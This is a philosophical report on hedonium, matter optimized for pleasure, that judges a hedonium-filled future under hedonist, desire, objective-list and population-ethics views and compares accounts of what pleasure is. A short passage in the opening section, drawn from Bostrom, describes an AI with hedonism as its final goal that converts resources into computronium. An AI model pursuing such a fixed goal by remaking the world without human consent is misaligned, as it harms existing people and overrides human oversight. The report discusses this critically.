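# Judging a future of optimized pleasure by desire, objective-list and complexity-of-value theories

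## What hedonium is and the theories used to judge it

Hedonium is hypothetical matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of resources. Writers on ethics and the long-term future use it to ask what a civilization able to reshape whole galaxies should turn them into. A universe filled with hedonium ranks at or near the top under hedonism, the theory that only pleasure is good for anyone in itself, but is close to worthless under many other theories. Anyone judging a proposal to create hedonium therefore needs to know which theory each verdict depends on.

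*illusionists should try to build hedonium*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), recommends building simple forms of hedonium as a small-scale research project, provided that the happiness takes few resources to produce and requires no major sacrifices of other things of value. Converting the reachable universe into hedonium would not meet that condition, because nothing would remain for those other things.

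### Origin and definition

In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Carl Shulman (2012) introduced the word "hedonium" for computing matter optimized for pleasure per unit of energy, and called its counterpart for pain "dolorium". He noted that the Sun puts out many times more energy than life on Earth uses, and that animal nervous systems use only part of that. Efficient computers could run emulations of those nervous systems using much less energy. A designer who cared only about pleasure could then make hedonium by streamlining the software until it had only the features that pleasure requires.

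His interest was in the arithmetic of hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that leaves the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Once a civilization spends a nontrivial share of a galaxy on either material, human and animal life hardly affects the total, which comes to roughly

(expected hedonium × H) − (expected dolorium × D),

where H is the number of units of pleasure per joule and D the number of units of pain per joule. Shulman's default expectation was that H equals D.

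Computronium is matter organized in the best way for any kind of computation, from weather models to minds. Hedonium is usually pictured as computronium used only to produce pleasure. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) describes an artificial intelligence (AI) that has hedonism as its final goal, makes computronium, and uses it to run digital minds in states of euphoria. To get more pleasure from the same resources, the AI leaves out every mental faculty not needed for pleasure, such as memory, sensory perception, language and executive function (the capacity to plan and to control one's own behaviour). It might simulate reward circuitry and little else. It might also model minds coarsely, without the lower-level workings of neurons, replace frequent computations with a lookup table of stored results, or let many minds share most of their machinery.

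The AI can take these shortcuts only if they preserve pleasure as the AI defines it. How simple the result can be therefore depends on what pleasure is, and the AI would repeat any error in its definition across the cosmos. If the definition is right, the end product is a bliss unit, a minimal system that has a pleasant experience and little or nothing else. The experience need not be ecstatic. As the philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) points out in a reply to Shulman, a hedonistic utilitarian wants the largest sum of pleasure, and many mild pleasures might add up to more than a few intense ones.

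The word "utilitronium" has several meanings. Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019) uses it narrowly, for fairly homogeneous matter and energy optimized for raw bliss, which is the same thing as hedonium. The EA Forum's *Hedonium* entry also records a broader use, for whatever a utilitarian takes to be the ultimate bearer of value, such as satisfied preferences. The Alignment Forum's *Utilitronium* entry applies the word more broadly still, to matter optimized for any goal, and notes that complex goals have no homogeneous optimum. Utilitronium in these broader senses need not feel anything, but hedonium (or "orgasmium", an older name still used on the discussion site LessWrong) must by definition.

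### Three theories of well-being

Well-being is how well a life or a moment goes for the one who has it. Most philosophers sort theories of well-being as Derek Parfit did in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against his scheme but acknowledges that it is the standard one.

According to hedonism, well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the best-known modern hedonist, measured a pleasure by its duration and intensity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes what is good for someone from what makes it good. A complete hedonist believes that pleasure is what is good for us, and that its pleasantness makes it good. Someone could accept the first claim but hold that pleasure is good for us because it fulfils our nature. That person has no ready reason to think pleasure is good for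 a bliss unit, which does not share our nature.

Desire theories hold that well-being consists in getting what one wants. A desire is satisfied when the world is as the person wants it to be, whether or not the person finds out. My wish that my daughter arrive safely is satisfied when she arrives, even if I never hear about it. Some versions count only present desires, others the desires of a whole life, and others the desires a person would have with full information. Even on the last kind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, satisfying a desire benefits a person only if they actually have it. Desire theories become hard to tell apart from hedonism if a pleasure is simply an experience that its subject wants to continue.

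Objective-list theories name several things, such as knowledge and friendship, that are good for someone whether or not that person wants or enjoys them. Some defenders, called perfectionists, say that each item is on the list because it perfects human nature. Others think the items have nothing in common except that each makes a life go better. Pleasure is normally on the list. Pummer (2017) notes that most pluralists accept that pleasure is good for people and deny only that it is the sole such good. An objective-list theorist can therefore grant that a bliss unit's existence contains something good, but disagree with the hedonist about how much is missing and how much that lack should count.

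### What is good for someone and what is good

Each of these theories describes what is good *for* a subject. Ranking futures also requires an axiology, a theory of how good whole outcomes are.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses two imaginary worlds to illustrate the gap between what is good for someone and what is good, full stop. One contains nothing but a beautiful painting by Vermeer. If that world has value, the value is not good for anyone, including the painting. The other contains a single person whose life is good for that person, which leaves open whether the world itself is good. G. E. Moore thought that talk of "good for me" added nothing, because it could only mean that the pleasure I get is good or that my getting it is good. Most later philosophers keep the two ideas apart. This lets a critic of hedonium agree that every bliss unit fares as well as the hedonist claims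 and still deny that a cosmos of them is a good outcome, perhaps because variety or beauty counts too. Welfarism, the view that only well-being is ultimately valuable, rules out that reply.

A welfarist still has to say how the well-being of many subjects combines. On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of its members' well-being, w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ. For n identical bliss units, each with well-being w, that sum is n × w, so the total can be large even if w is very small, as long as n is large enough. Critical-level views instead subtract a fixed positive amount c for each member, which gives n × (w − c), and variable-value views mix the total with the average. The total view fits most naturally with a plan to make as many bliss units as the universe can hold.

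### Why the theories agree today and may not later

Someone who runs a hospital or a charity can usually ignore the differences between these theories. Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) gives two reasons. We mostly help people by providing things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as money, education and health. The objective goods that people say they want also mostly seem to improve their experience. People typically want friendship, enjoy it and are better off for having it, so hedonists, desire theorists and objective-list theorists all recommend it.

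The agreement holds for creatures like us because evolution and upbringing tied our pleasures, though loosely, to our wants and to our dealings with the world. A civilization that can design minds could separate them. Bostrom's AI does this when it keeps the reward circuitry but deletes memory, perception and language, which are most of what a mind needs to know anything, achieve anything or make a friend.

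Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future full of "happiness machines", blissful beings without meaningful autonomy or growth. An objective-list theorist may think this future has lost almost everything of value. They give equal space to the opposite mistake, in which people fill the future with striving, understanding, art and close relationships. If conscious experience is all that matters, that future might waste a tremendous quantity of resources that could have supported happiness machines. Neither choice is safe on every theory, and the inhabitants' contentment would not show whether the choice was a mistake.

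### Three test futures

Actual proposals would differ in many details, so this report applies each theory to a few simple cases.

| Future | Use of the resources | Illustrative yield for equal resources |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | All available resources go to identical bliss units | 100 units of pleasure and nothing else |
| Varied | The same resources support diverse lives | 1 unit each of pleasure, knowledge, achievement, friendship and autonomy |
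| Reserve | As in the uniform future, except that one galaxy is kept for existing people and their descendants | As in the uniform future, outside the one galaxy |

The reserve future follows a compromise proposed by Bostrom, which Haggstrom (2014) quotes and disputes in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the number of reachable galaxies at about 20 billion, so reserving one diverts about a 20-billionth of the resources from hedonium.

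The yields in the table are invented. The 100 to 1 ratio in pleasure represents what a designer might gain from shortcuts like those Bostrom lists, and the true figure could be far higher or lower. A unit of friendship need not be worth as much as a unit of pleasure. Each theory has its own weights, and hedonism gives zero weight to everything except pleasure. A desire theorist would also need to know what anyone in these futures wants, which the table doesn't show.

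A deeper worry about the figure of 100 is that it assumes pleasure can be measured. Knutsson doubts that we know what a unit of pleasure is, or even whether pleasure comes in quantities that can be added and subtracted. One proposal defines the unit as the smallest difference in pleasure that a subject can notice. But a machine built to produce as many of these differences as possible might not seem to us to enjoy itself more than a human does. The test futures assume that pleasure can be measured and summed. This is a large concession to the hedonist, and a reader who rejects it already has one reason to doubt the case for hedonium.

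### What "nearly worthless" means

"Worthless" is easy to say and hard to compare between theories, so it needs a scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill give extinction the value 0 and the best feasible future the value 1. By the latter they mean a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Gambles fix the points in between. A future has the value 0.01 if it is exactly as good as a 1 per cent chance of the best feasible future with extinction otherwise. (The scale fits only theories that can rank any two prospects, and some theories cannot.)

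A future is nearly worthless when its value is close to 0. Suppose a hedonist ranks the uniform future as the best feasible one. In the illustrative numbers, it has 100 units of pleasure and the varied future has 1, so the varied future scores 0.01. Critics of the uniform future call it nearly worthless, but a hedonist who adds up pleasure must say the same of the varied future, however much knowledge and friendship it contains.

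Each theory has its own 0 and 1, and which futures count as extinction can also depend on the theory. Moorhouse and MacAskill define extinction as the end of the human population without a morally valuable successor. The uniform future has no humans left. A hedonist considers the bliss units a valuable successor, but for someone who finds no value in them, the uniform future is extinction and has a value of exactly 0.

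A future can be worthless without being bad. A bad future has a value below 0, which makes it worse than extinction, and a universe of dolorium would be the clearest example. A critic who puts hedonium near 0 need not claim that anyone in it suffers. The critic objects that hedonium displaces people who are alive now and everything else that the same matter could have supported. If the only alternative were an empty universe, that critic would have little reason to prefer either.

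Some views can give an outcome a value below 0 even if it contains no suffering. On a critical-level view, a bliss unit whose well-being w is positive but less than c contributes a negative amount, so adding more such units makes the outcome worse. Moorhouse and MacAskill draw this conclusion about happy but very short-lived beings. A designer who reduced each bliss unit to a brief moment of pleasure could therefore produce an outcome that is excellent on the total view but worse than nothing on a critical-level view, even though each unit has the same well-being on both views.

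## Why hedonism ranks a hedonium future at the top

Hedonism cannot rank whole futures by itself. The full case for a universe of hedonium has four premises:

1. Pleasure is the only thing good for anyone in itself, and pain the only thing bad.
2. The value of an outcome is the sum of the well-being in it.
3. It makes no difference where or when a pleasure occurs, or what kind of being has it.
4. Some arrangement of matter yields more pleasure per unit of resources than any other, and the civilization in question can build it.

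The rest is arithmetic. Suppose the civilization has R units of resources and divides them among n uses, with rᵢ going to use i. If each unit spent on use i yields pᵢ units of pleasure, after subtracting any pain, then the outcome is worth

r₁p₁ + r₂p₂ + … + rₙpₙ.

The amounts r₁ to rₙ add up to R, so the total is largest when all resources go to the use with the highest p, which is hedonium by definition. With illustrative yields of 100 for the uniform future and 1 for the varied future, an even split of the resources gives 50.5, and moving more resources to bliss units raises the total. Even the reserve future totals very slightly less than the uniform one. The calculation assumes that yields stay constant however much hedonium the civilization builds.

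Someone can accept the first premise and reject the second. In *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003), Roger Crisp defends hedonism only as a theory of well-being, and points out that it is consistent with aesthetic or moral values that benefit nobody. In his later book *Reasons and the Good*, he holds that all ultimate reasons for action come from well-being. Fletcher (2007), in *Wrongness, Welfarism and Evolution*, tests that claim with two worlds that have equal numbers of virtuous and vicious people. In one world the virtuous have a well-being of 110 and the vicious 100, and in the other the figures are reversed. The first world seems better, which suggests that something besides total well-being can matter when the totals are equal, though it doesn't show that anything could outweigh a hundredfold difference in pleasure.

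The philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette argues for the third premise in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* (2023), starting from the experience of pain. When she is in pain, it seems to her that anyone who can help ought to, not only that she has a reason to escape it. She also doubts that any deep fact connects the moments of a person's life in a way that would make a pleasure matter more to one agent than to another. On her view, a very happy pig may have a more valuable life than a barely happy human. If so, a bliss unit's simplicity is no reason to discount its pleasure.

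An egoistic hedonist counts only their own pleasure, so they have no reason to want distant galaxies full of pleasure. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer offer an evolutionary argument against egoism, but Crisp (2016) replies in *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure* that egoism and impartial benevolence are equally vulnerable to such arguments. Even someone who is sure of the first premise therefore needs a separate argument for the third.

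### The mistake of picturing happy people

None of the four premises refers to people or lives, though people drawn to hedonium often imagine a vast number of happy people, perhaps living in simulations. At present only creatures with lives can feel pleasure, so anyone who wants more pleasure has to make lives go better. Once engineers can produce pleasure without producing a life, increasing pleasure will no longer require making lives go better.

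Suppose a designer wants to simulate the joy of having a marriage proposal accepted. Running the moment of the answer on a loop would take far less computation than simulating the years of courtship. Simulating people together also takes more computation than simulating them alone. If each of 1,000 simulated people has to carry a mental model of every other, the simulation needs 999,000 models, whereas 1,000 solitary minds surrounded by trees and rocks need none. The solitary minds could each be less happy and still yield more pleasure in total, because the same resources would support more of them. A butterfly sipping nectar might even yield the most pleasure per unit of computation, in which case the four premises imply that a universe filled with such moments would be best.

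A hedonist may answer that pleasure requires consciousness, and that consciousness requires memory, plans or a sense of oneself through time, so efficient pleasure would resemble a life. This may be right, but it is a guess about how minds work. Anyone who would reject the looped proposal if the guess were wrong does not think that pleasure alone matters. Similarly, someone who promotes economic output because it tends to accompany welfare, and would stop if it no longer did, cares about welfare rather than output.

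The hedonist could instead count a pleasure only when it occurs within a life. This excludes the loop and the butterfly moments, but the hedonist needs a reason for the restriction, and the likely reasons (that lives contain relationships, or growth, or a story) look like goods other than pleasure. Someone judging a proposal for hedonium should therefore imagine it without any people and see whether it still appeals.

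### The felt goodness of pleasure

The most direct argument for the first premise is that we can observe the goodness of pleasure. Rawlette imagines a scientist listing the qualities in human experience. After the colours, sounds and smells, two qualities remain that the scientist can describe only as "good" and "bad". On Rawlette's view, these qualities give the words their basic meaning, so being intrinsically good just is having the felt quality of goodness.

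G. E. Moore objected to all such definitions because "Is pleasure good?" remains an open question, while "Is pleasure pleasant?" does not. Rawlette answers that "good" has several senses. She thinks a torturer's pleasure is intrinsically good, but the disposition to enjoy torture does so much harm that the pleasure is not good all things considered. This is why it makes sense to say that not everything pleasant is good. If someone sincerely said that pleasant feelings were intrinsically bad in every way, she would suspect they meant some other feeling.

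She also cites evidence that all pleasures share one quality. A designer of hedonium would need such a quality to have a single thing to maximize. In experiments by Michel Cabanac and others, people rated very different pleasures and displeasures on a common scale, and their later choices tended to produce the highest sum of ratings. Nelson (2020) builds on this idea in his theory of "basic prudential hedonism", which holds that all pleasures feel fundamentally alike and that the welfare in a life is the amount of pleasure minus pain.

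Even if we can feel that pleasure is good, other things might be good too. In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, the philosopher Neil Sinhababu tries to rule this out by arguing that only phenomenal introspection is independently reliable in producing moral beliefs. Phenomenal introspection means looking inward at an experience to see what it is like. He thinks we can reliably learn through it that pleasure is good, just as we learn that sounds have volume. He argues in *The epistemic argument for hedonism* that people disagree so widely about moral fundamentals that many of them must be wrong, so the other processes behind their beliefs can't be trusted.

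Sinhababu accepts that hedonism is counterintuitive. His conclusion is weaker than the first premise because he doubts, but does not deny, that anything besides pleasure is good. Someone who only doubts the value of friendship cannot score the friendship in the varied future at exactly 0.

In *Against Meta-Ethical Hedonism* (2022), Joe Carlsmith attacks the appeal to introspection itself. If the value of pleasure is something over and above the pleasure, direct acquaintance with the feeling gives no access to the value. Rawlette avoids this problem by treating the two as identical, but that is a philosophical thesis, and a person who introspects on a pleasant feeling may find only that it is pleasant. Philosophers also disagree about the thesis. Sharon Street, whom Rawlette quotes, holds that the badness of pain depends on our evaluative attitudes. If disagreement discredits the belief that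 friendship is good, it should also reduce confidence that introspection detects goodness.

### Crisp's pleasureless life

Much of *Hedonism Reconsidered* answers Robert Nozick's thought experiment of a machine that supplies any experience one likes. Crisp's most useful argument for judging hedonium considers the reverse case, a woman who writes a great novel, makes scientific advances, possesses the virtues and lives autonomously, but takes no pleasure in any of it. He asks whether such a life could be of any value to her. If it could not, achievement and knowledge are not good for people on their own.

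Goods other than pleasure might still add value in combination with it. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of a moment is its enjoyment multiplied by its achievement. R then scores 0, as Crisp's argument requires, but so does every bliss unit. Crisp considers combinations of this kind and asks why, if appreciation can add value alongside enjoyment, it cannot add value alone. One possible answer is that it multiplies the value of enjoyment, and so adds nothing when there is no enjoyment. The case of R therefore counts against objective-list theories on which each item is good separately, but gives much less support to the claim that pleasure is enough.

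Part of Crisp's defence of hedonism counts against simple bliss. He imagines a reader of *Pride and Prejudice* who would not trade her enjoyment of the novel's wit and style for any amount of pleasure from iced lemonade. He argues that a hedonist can agree with her, because the wit and style explain why she enjoys the book so much more. But if no amount of one enjoyment makes up for the loss of another, pleasures do not simply add up. A hedonist's best future might then need minds able to follow a novel, so the case for hedonium fits Nelson's austere hedonism better than Crisp's.

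Crisp also changed his account of pleasure. In the 2003 draft, a pleasure is an experience that its subject desires because of how it feels. In the published *Hedonism Reconsidered*, Crisp (2006) defends the older view that enjoyment has a special "feeling tone". A bliss unit without desires could have pleasure on the 2006 account but not on the 2003 one. In the draft he claims only that hedonism is reasonable, meaning not clearly implausible, and that claim is much too weak to justify a plan to convert galaxies.

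### Whether evolution explains away the other goods

Most people care about achievement and honesty for their own sake, and a hedonist has to explain why. Crisp suggests that hunter-gatherers who achieved more in the field received more food, esteem and status from their fellows, and that we inherited the habit of valuing achievement. Understanding may count as a kind of achievement and have the same origin. He concedes that pleasure has an evolutionary history too, but its value seems to depend less on other people's opinions. Cultures differ over the value of individuality and accomplishment, while people everywhere have sought pleasure and avoided pain.

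Fletcher replies that the evolutionary explanation of our respect for achievement works equally well against pleasure. Pleasure moved early humans to eat, have children and learn about their surroundings, so those who felt it strongly and valued it did better. A hedonist who thinks that an evolutionary origin discredits our respect for achievement should think the same of our respect for pleasure. Fletcher also asks why an evolutionary origin undermines beliefs about value but not mathematical beliefs. The fact that everyone seeks pleasure doesn't help Crisp much, since we would expect natural selection to produce that behavior.

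The hedonist has one good reply, that we know pleasure is good by feeling it, whatever the feeling's origin. But the argument from evolution then depends on the argument from introspection. Anyone who rejects the argument from introspection has no separate reason to accept the one from evolution, so the two aren't independent evidence for assessing hedonium.

### How much pleasure and pain a joule can buy

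The fourth premise is about engineering. A civilization that can make hedonium can also make dolorium, its painful counterpart, and a hedonist must subtract the pain from the pleasure. Shulman expects hedonium and dolorium to be equally efficient because pleasure and pain seem to have the same requirements. If one has to be open to conscious reflection, or connected to memory and decision-making, so does the other.

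Our own experience suggests that pain and pleasure are not symmetrical, since the pain of a deadly injury may well exceed the pleasure of an orgasm. Shulman attributes this to natural selection. Death reduces an animal's reproductive success far more than one sexual act increases it, so the pain evolved to be stronger. A designer of hedonium does not have to control an animal's behaviour and can turn pleasure up to the maximum. If hedonium and dolorium are symmetrical, a future needs only moderately more hedonium than dolorium to be good on balance for a hedonist, and Shulman thinks quite weak benevolence could be enough to bring that about.

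In the comments on Shulman's post, Gwern objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so pleasure might be intrinsically harder to create and maintain than pain. Shulman answered that evolution linked pain to damage, and that an artificial mind need not have that link. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* suggests that if our main motive is to satisfy bothersome needs, there may be no pleasure beyond perfect contentment, and nothing may be as good as the worst suffering is bad.

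Suppose a plan produces three units of hedonium, each containing 100 units of pleasure, for each unit of dolorium. If a unit of dolorium contains 100 units of pain, the balance is 300 − 100 = 200. If it contains 400 units of pain, the balance is 300 − 400 = −100. The uniform future contains no dolorium, so its rank does not depend on whether a unit of dolorium contains as much pain as a unit of hedonium contains pleasure, but the decision to attempt that future does, because the attempt could go wrong. Another commenter, Hedonic Treader, warned that powerful hedonists would give their rivals a motive to threaten torture on a huge scale, so a future likely to contain much hedonium is also more likely to contain much dolorium.

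### Why the best plan may be many mild pleasures

In *The potatium shockwave*, Trammell (2019) questions the usual assumption that hedonium would be ecstatic. He considers self-replicating robots that spread from planet to planet producing pleasure. If each further increase in the intensity of an experience takes more resources than the last, the robots do better to create many mediocre experiences and move on than to optimize every planet fully.

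A small example with invented numbers shows why. Each planet supports one experience. Reaching a planet and setting up there takes 4 units of resources, and producing an experience of intensity x takes another x² units. Raising the intensity from 1 to 2 therefore takes 3 more units, but raising it from 9 to 10 takes 19 more. The robots have 1,040 units in total.

| Intensity on each planet | Cost per planet | Planets | Total pleasure | Value with a critical level of 3 |
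|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 208 | 208 | −416 |
| 2 | 8 | 130 | 260 | −130 |
| 4 | 20 | 52 | 208 | 52 |
| 10 | 104 | 10 | 100 | 70 |

Pleasure per unit of resources is x / (4 + x²), which is highest when x is 2. At that intensity, a new planet uses 4 units of resources for each unit of pleasure, while raising an existing planet from 2 to 3 would use 5 units for one more unit of pleasure. Below an intensity of 2, setting up planets uses too large a share of the resources.

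The result depends on the robots having room to expand. If they can reach only 10 planets, stopping at intensity 2 gives a total of 20 and leaves 960 units unused, so they should raise each planet to intensity 10. A time limit has a similar effect, because a planet settled shortly before the end has little time to produce anything. Trammell expects plans with a finite horizon to move towards more intense experiences as the returns on expansion diminish.

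Hedonium remains at the top of the hedonist's ranking in each of these cases, since it is by definition whatever yields the most pleasure per unit. The cases differ in how hedonium would feel. The table's last column subtracts 3 from the well-being of every experience, as a critical-level view would, which makes the hedonist's top-ranked plan worse than an empty universe. "Potatium" recalls the lives of "muzak and potatoes" in Parfit's discussion of the Repugnant Conclusion, the implication of the total view that enough lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of excellent ones. *The Repugnant Conclusion Isn't*, an EA Forum post, defends such a world as tranquil, with small pleasures and no suffering.

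### How far sympathizers would go

The boldest advocates of hedonium want an aligned AI to pack the universe as densely as possible with positive valence, the quality that makes a moment worth having again. They think people who are reluctant confuse value with its usual signs. They compare them to a man who has only ever seen one-dollar bills and may choose the larger of two piles of money, not noticing that the smaller one is made up of hundreds. On this account, people want variety and human company because these normally come with good experiences. A lifetime spent staring at a blank wall in the greatest possible bliss would then be better than an ordinary happy life. But the comparison with money works only if good experience is the only thing of value, as face value is with banknotes. Someone who wants a friend, as well as the feeling of having one, is not confusing value with its signs.

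*Illusionists should try to build hedonium* is far more cautious. It proposes a small research project and notes that nobody has yet laid out even a blueprint.

David Pearce, in the excerpt on Qualia Computing, accepts that classical utilitarianism seems to require converting all accessible matter into bliss, but for the foreseeable future he wants people to work for "information-sensitive gradients of intelligent bliss" instead. Minds with these gradients would always feel wonderful, but better at some times than at others, and the dips would guide them as pain does now. Uniform bliss cannot guide anyone, because intelligence depends on responding differently to good and bad news. Beings with gradients could still look after themselves and their surroundings. It is uncertain whether such minds are possible. That depends largely on why animals are motivated by both pleasure and pain rather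 than by one alone. Reducing Suffering's *Why Organisms Feel Both Suffering and Happiness* offers only speculative answers to that question.

Pearce thinks utilitronium appeals to almost no one, partly because people expect to lose themselves in it, whereas a happier version of their present life would keep most of their memories and values. He is not sure this fear is justified, since few people complain that ecstasy lasts too long or that they lose their sense of identity during it. His compromise is to leave people or their successors the region where they live, with their gradients of bliss, and convert the rest of the universe into utilitronium. This closely resembles the reserve future, and Pearce calls it theoretically inelegant. A strict classical utilitarian would have to count the spared region as a loss, though a negligible one.

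## Whether bliss about nothing counts as pleasure

The calculations so far credit every bliss unit with some quantity of pleasure. Some hedonists agree that pleasure is the only good but would put that quantity at zero, because on their account of pleasure a unit that cannot think about anything has none. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on hedonism notes, a hedonist need not commit to any particular account of what pleasure is.

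### Pleasure as a feeling

Felt-quality theories hold that an experience is a pleasure because of how it feels. The simplest version is the distinctive feeling theory, which Ben Bramble (2013) defends in *The distinctive feeling theory of pleasure*. It holds that all pleasant experiences are pleasant because they contain the same special feeling. If Bramble is right, a bliss unit needs only that feeling to count as pleasure.

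The standard objection is that pleasures do not seem to share a common feeling. Eating good food, walking briskly in the country and listening to music are all pleasant, but it is hard to name a sensation they have in common. Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, looked for such a feeling in his own pleasures and did not find one.

Bramble answers that the feeling is usually spread through an experience in amounts too small to pick out individually, and that people are poor observers of their own experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) adds that attending closely to a pleasure may weaken it, which would make a common feeling hard to notice. These replies explain how we could overlook such a feeling, but they give little reason to think it exists.

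Two other felt-quality theories don't treat pleasantness as a separate ingredient of an experience. Shelly Kagan compares pleasantness to volume. A symphony, rain and birdsong have no component in common, but we can still rank them by loudness. Crisp compares enjoyment to colour, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Reasons and the Good*. Red and blue are different ways of being coloured, and the enjoyments of sunbathing and lemonade are different ways of being enjoyable.

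Both comparisons suggest that the barest kind of hedonium, made of units of pleasantness alone, is impossible. Nothing can be loud without being a sound, or coloured without being some particular colour. If pleasantness works like this, it must belong to some experience, such as warmth or a sweet taste, and a designer would have to include one in every unit.

Bramble thinks the comparison of pleasure with volume fails. If you turn a tune down to zero, the tune is gone, but boredom can remove all the pleasure from an afternoon in the park and leave the rest of the experience in place. This shows that the experience can occur without the pleasure, but bare bliss would require pleasure to occur without any other experience, which the example doesn't establish.

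*Hedonic Tone and the Heterogeneity of Pleasure* suggests that we stop looking for a single quality that all pleasures share and accept that there are several "hedonic tones". Bliss units could then be pleasant by having one of these tones, even if they weren't about anything. But "the most pleasure" would have no definite meaning unless a designer knew how much of one tone equals a given amount of another.

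### Pleasure as an attitude

Fred Feldman's theory needs no common feeling. In *Happiness and Subjective Desire Satisfaction*, Feldman (2007) treats pleasure as an attitude, being pleased about some state of affairs. His example is Bob, who is pleased to degree +8 that he will soon be at Lake Winnipesaukee, and at the same moment displeased, to degree −23, that it is motorcycle week in Laconia. If Bob has no other attitudes of this kind, his happiness at that moment is 8 − 23 = −15. In general, happiness at a moment is the sum

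i₁ + i₂ + … + iₖ,

where each i is the intensity of one attitude, and happiness over a longer period is the integral of these sums. The essay is about happiness, but Feldman also makes attitudinal pleasure the basis of how good a life is in his book *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004).

Bob need not feel any pleasant sensation. Feldman adds that a sensation is pleasant when its subject is pleased to be having it. Fanciullo, in *Unconscious Pleasure as Dispositional Pleasure*, gives the example of a warm shower after a freezing day, where the bather feels the warmth and is pleased that they feel it. Chris Heathwood goes further and reduces the attitude to a desire combined with a belief. On Feldman's theory, pleasures can feel completely different from each other because they have the attitude in common. The same sensation can also be pleasant on some occasions and not on others. Feldman describes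 a man who searches for years for a beer he once loved, finds it, and no longer enjoys it although it tastes the same.

Now apply the theory to a bliss unit that has a feeling but cannot represent anything:

1. A subject's welfare at a moment is the sum of the intensities of its attitudinal pleasures and displeasures.
2. A subject can be pleased about something only while thinking of it.
3. A unit that cannot represent anything is not thinking of anything.
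4. So its sum has no terms, and its welfare is 0.

Feldman accepts the second step. Zero multiplied by the number of units is still 0, so the uniform future's pleasure drops from 100 units to 0 in the illustrative figures. The varied future keeps its 1 unit if its inhabitants are pleased about things. It is then better on pleasure alone, without any appeal to the value of knowledge or friendship.

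The argument applies equally to pain. Being displeased also requires an object, so a unit in objectless agony would score 0, and a universe full of such units would not be bad. Many people will find this harder to accept than the conclusion about bliss. Anyone who uses the argument against hedonium should either accept both conclusions or explain why pain is different.

*The Nature of Pleasure* (2007) raises the further objection that pleasure without any feel is implausible, and recommends that Feldman give the attitude a feel of its own. If he doesn't, the most efficient source of pleasure might be a machine that is intensely pleased about some fact but feels nothing, which few people have in mind when they imagine a universe of bliss.

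### Being pleased about the feeling itself

A designer could answer Feldman by making each unit pleased about a feeling it has. A faint warmth would do as well as ecstasy, because on his theory all the value lies in the intensity of the attitude. But the feeling must be something other than the pleasure itself, since on this theory there is no pleasure until the attitude has an object.

Philosophers disagree about how much mental capacity this requires. To be pleased that I am warm, I apparently have to represent both myself and the warmth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this is too much to ask of babies and young animals, which plainly enjoy things. Feldman's defenders can lower the requirement until babies meet it, but then a fairly simple bliss unit may meet it too. If they keep the requirement high, it rules out babies as well as the unit.

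Feldman takes being pleased to be an attitude like belief, so theories of belief give some idea of what a bliss unit might need in order to be pleased. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes a popular family of theories on which to believe something is to be disposed to behave in certain ways. On these theories, a unit that couldn't respond to anything would have no beliefs, whatever its designer wrote in its memory. But even a simple learning program might have beliefs if it responded to changes in its surroundings in ways that promoted its goals. A bliss unit would therefore need some capacity to respond on such theories, but perhaps not much.

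Elizabeth Anscombe's work suggests a less demanding solution. She pointed out that a person can enjoy riding without enjoying the thought that they are riding, or the reverse. For example, a rider may hate riding but be pleased to be getting exercise. If enjoyment can attach directly to an activity, then a baby can enjoy suckling without having any thought about it, and a bliss unit could enjoy sensing warmth without having a concept of itself, though it would still need something to sense.

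### Moods and unnoticed pleasures

Some pleasures seem to have no object. Someone may enjoy a nap or a daydream, or wake up in a good mood for no reason. Psychologists who study mood say that it often has no object, and James Russell builds his account of emotion on "core affect", a good or bad feeling that is not in itself about anything.

Experiments support the idea that a good feeling can be separated from its object. People shown a smiling face without being aware of it came to like a drink they tried next, apparently because they attached the good feeling from the face to the drink. This shows that the brain can assign a pleasure to an object that did not cause it, but not that people can enjoy nothing, since the participants liked the drink. Ordinary good moods are better evidence that pleasure can lack an object.

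Feldman could say that a good mood always has a hidden object, perhaps how life is going. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Pleasure and the Good Life* replies that there could just as easily be a hidden feeling, which would support the theory he rejects. One of Feldman's own examples also makes his reply harder to defend. Susan, an unhappy graduate student, takes a drug and becomes fairly cheerful although her beliefs and desires stay the same. Feldman uses the case against a theory that defines happiness by belief and desire, and suggests that Susan need not be thinking any new, happier thoughts. He can still say that she has become pleased about things she was already thinking of, but it seems at least as natural to say that her mood improved first.

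The encyclopedia entry describes a view on which pleasure is a welcoming stance that usually attaches to activities and experiences but can exist alone. On this view, a bliss unit might be able to feel pleasure even if its bliss is about nothing.

Moods count against the claim that every pleasure has an object, but a critic of hedonium can fall back on a weaker claim, that only a creature *able* to be pleased about things can have pleasure. This allows for a person's aimless good mood but still excludes a bare bliss unit. Anscombe held a stronger view of this kind, that no momentary feeling could count as pleasure outside a larger background of motives and evaluations. The best counterexamples are infants, who have not yet developed such a background, and dying people who have lost it, since both seem to feel pleasure and pain. Both still have more of a mental life than a bliss unit, so they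 cast doubt on the weaker claim without refuting it.

Bramble also argues that we can have pleasures without being aware of them. A patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks lost his sense of smell and said that life had lost much of its savour, although he had rarely thought about smells. If he had been enjoying smells all along without noticing, pleasure does not require an attitude towards the pleasant thing. This would help the case for hedonium, because a unit stripped of attention and memory could hardly notice its own bliss.

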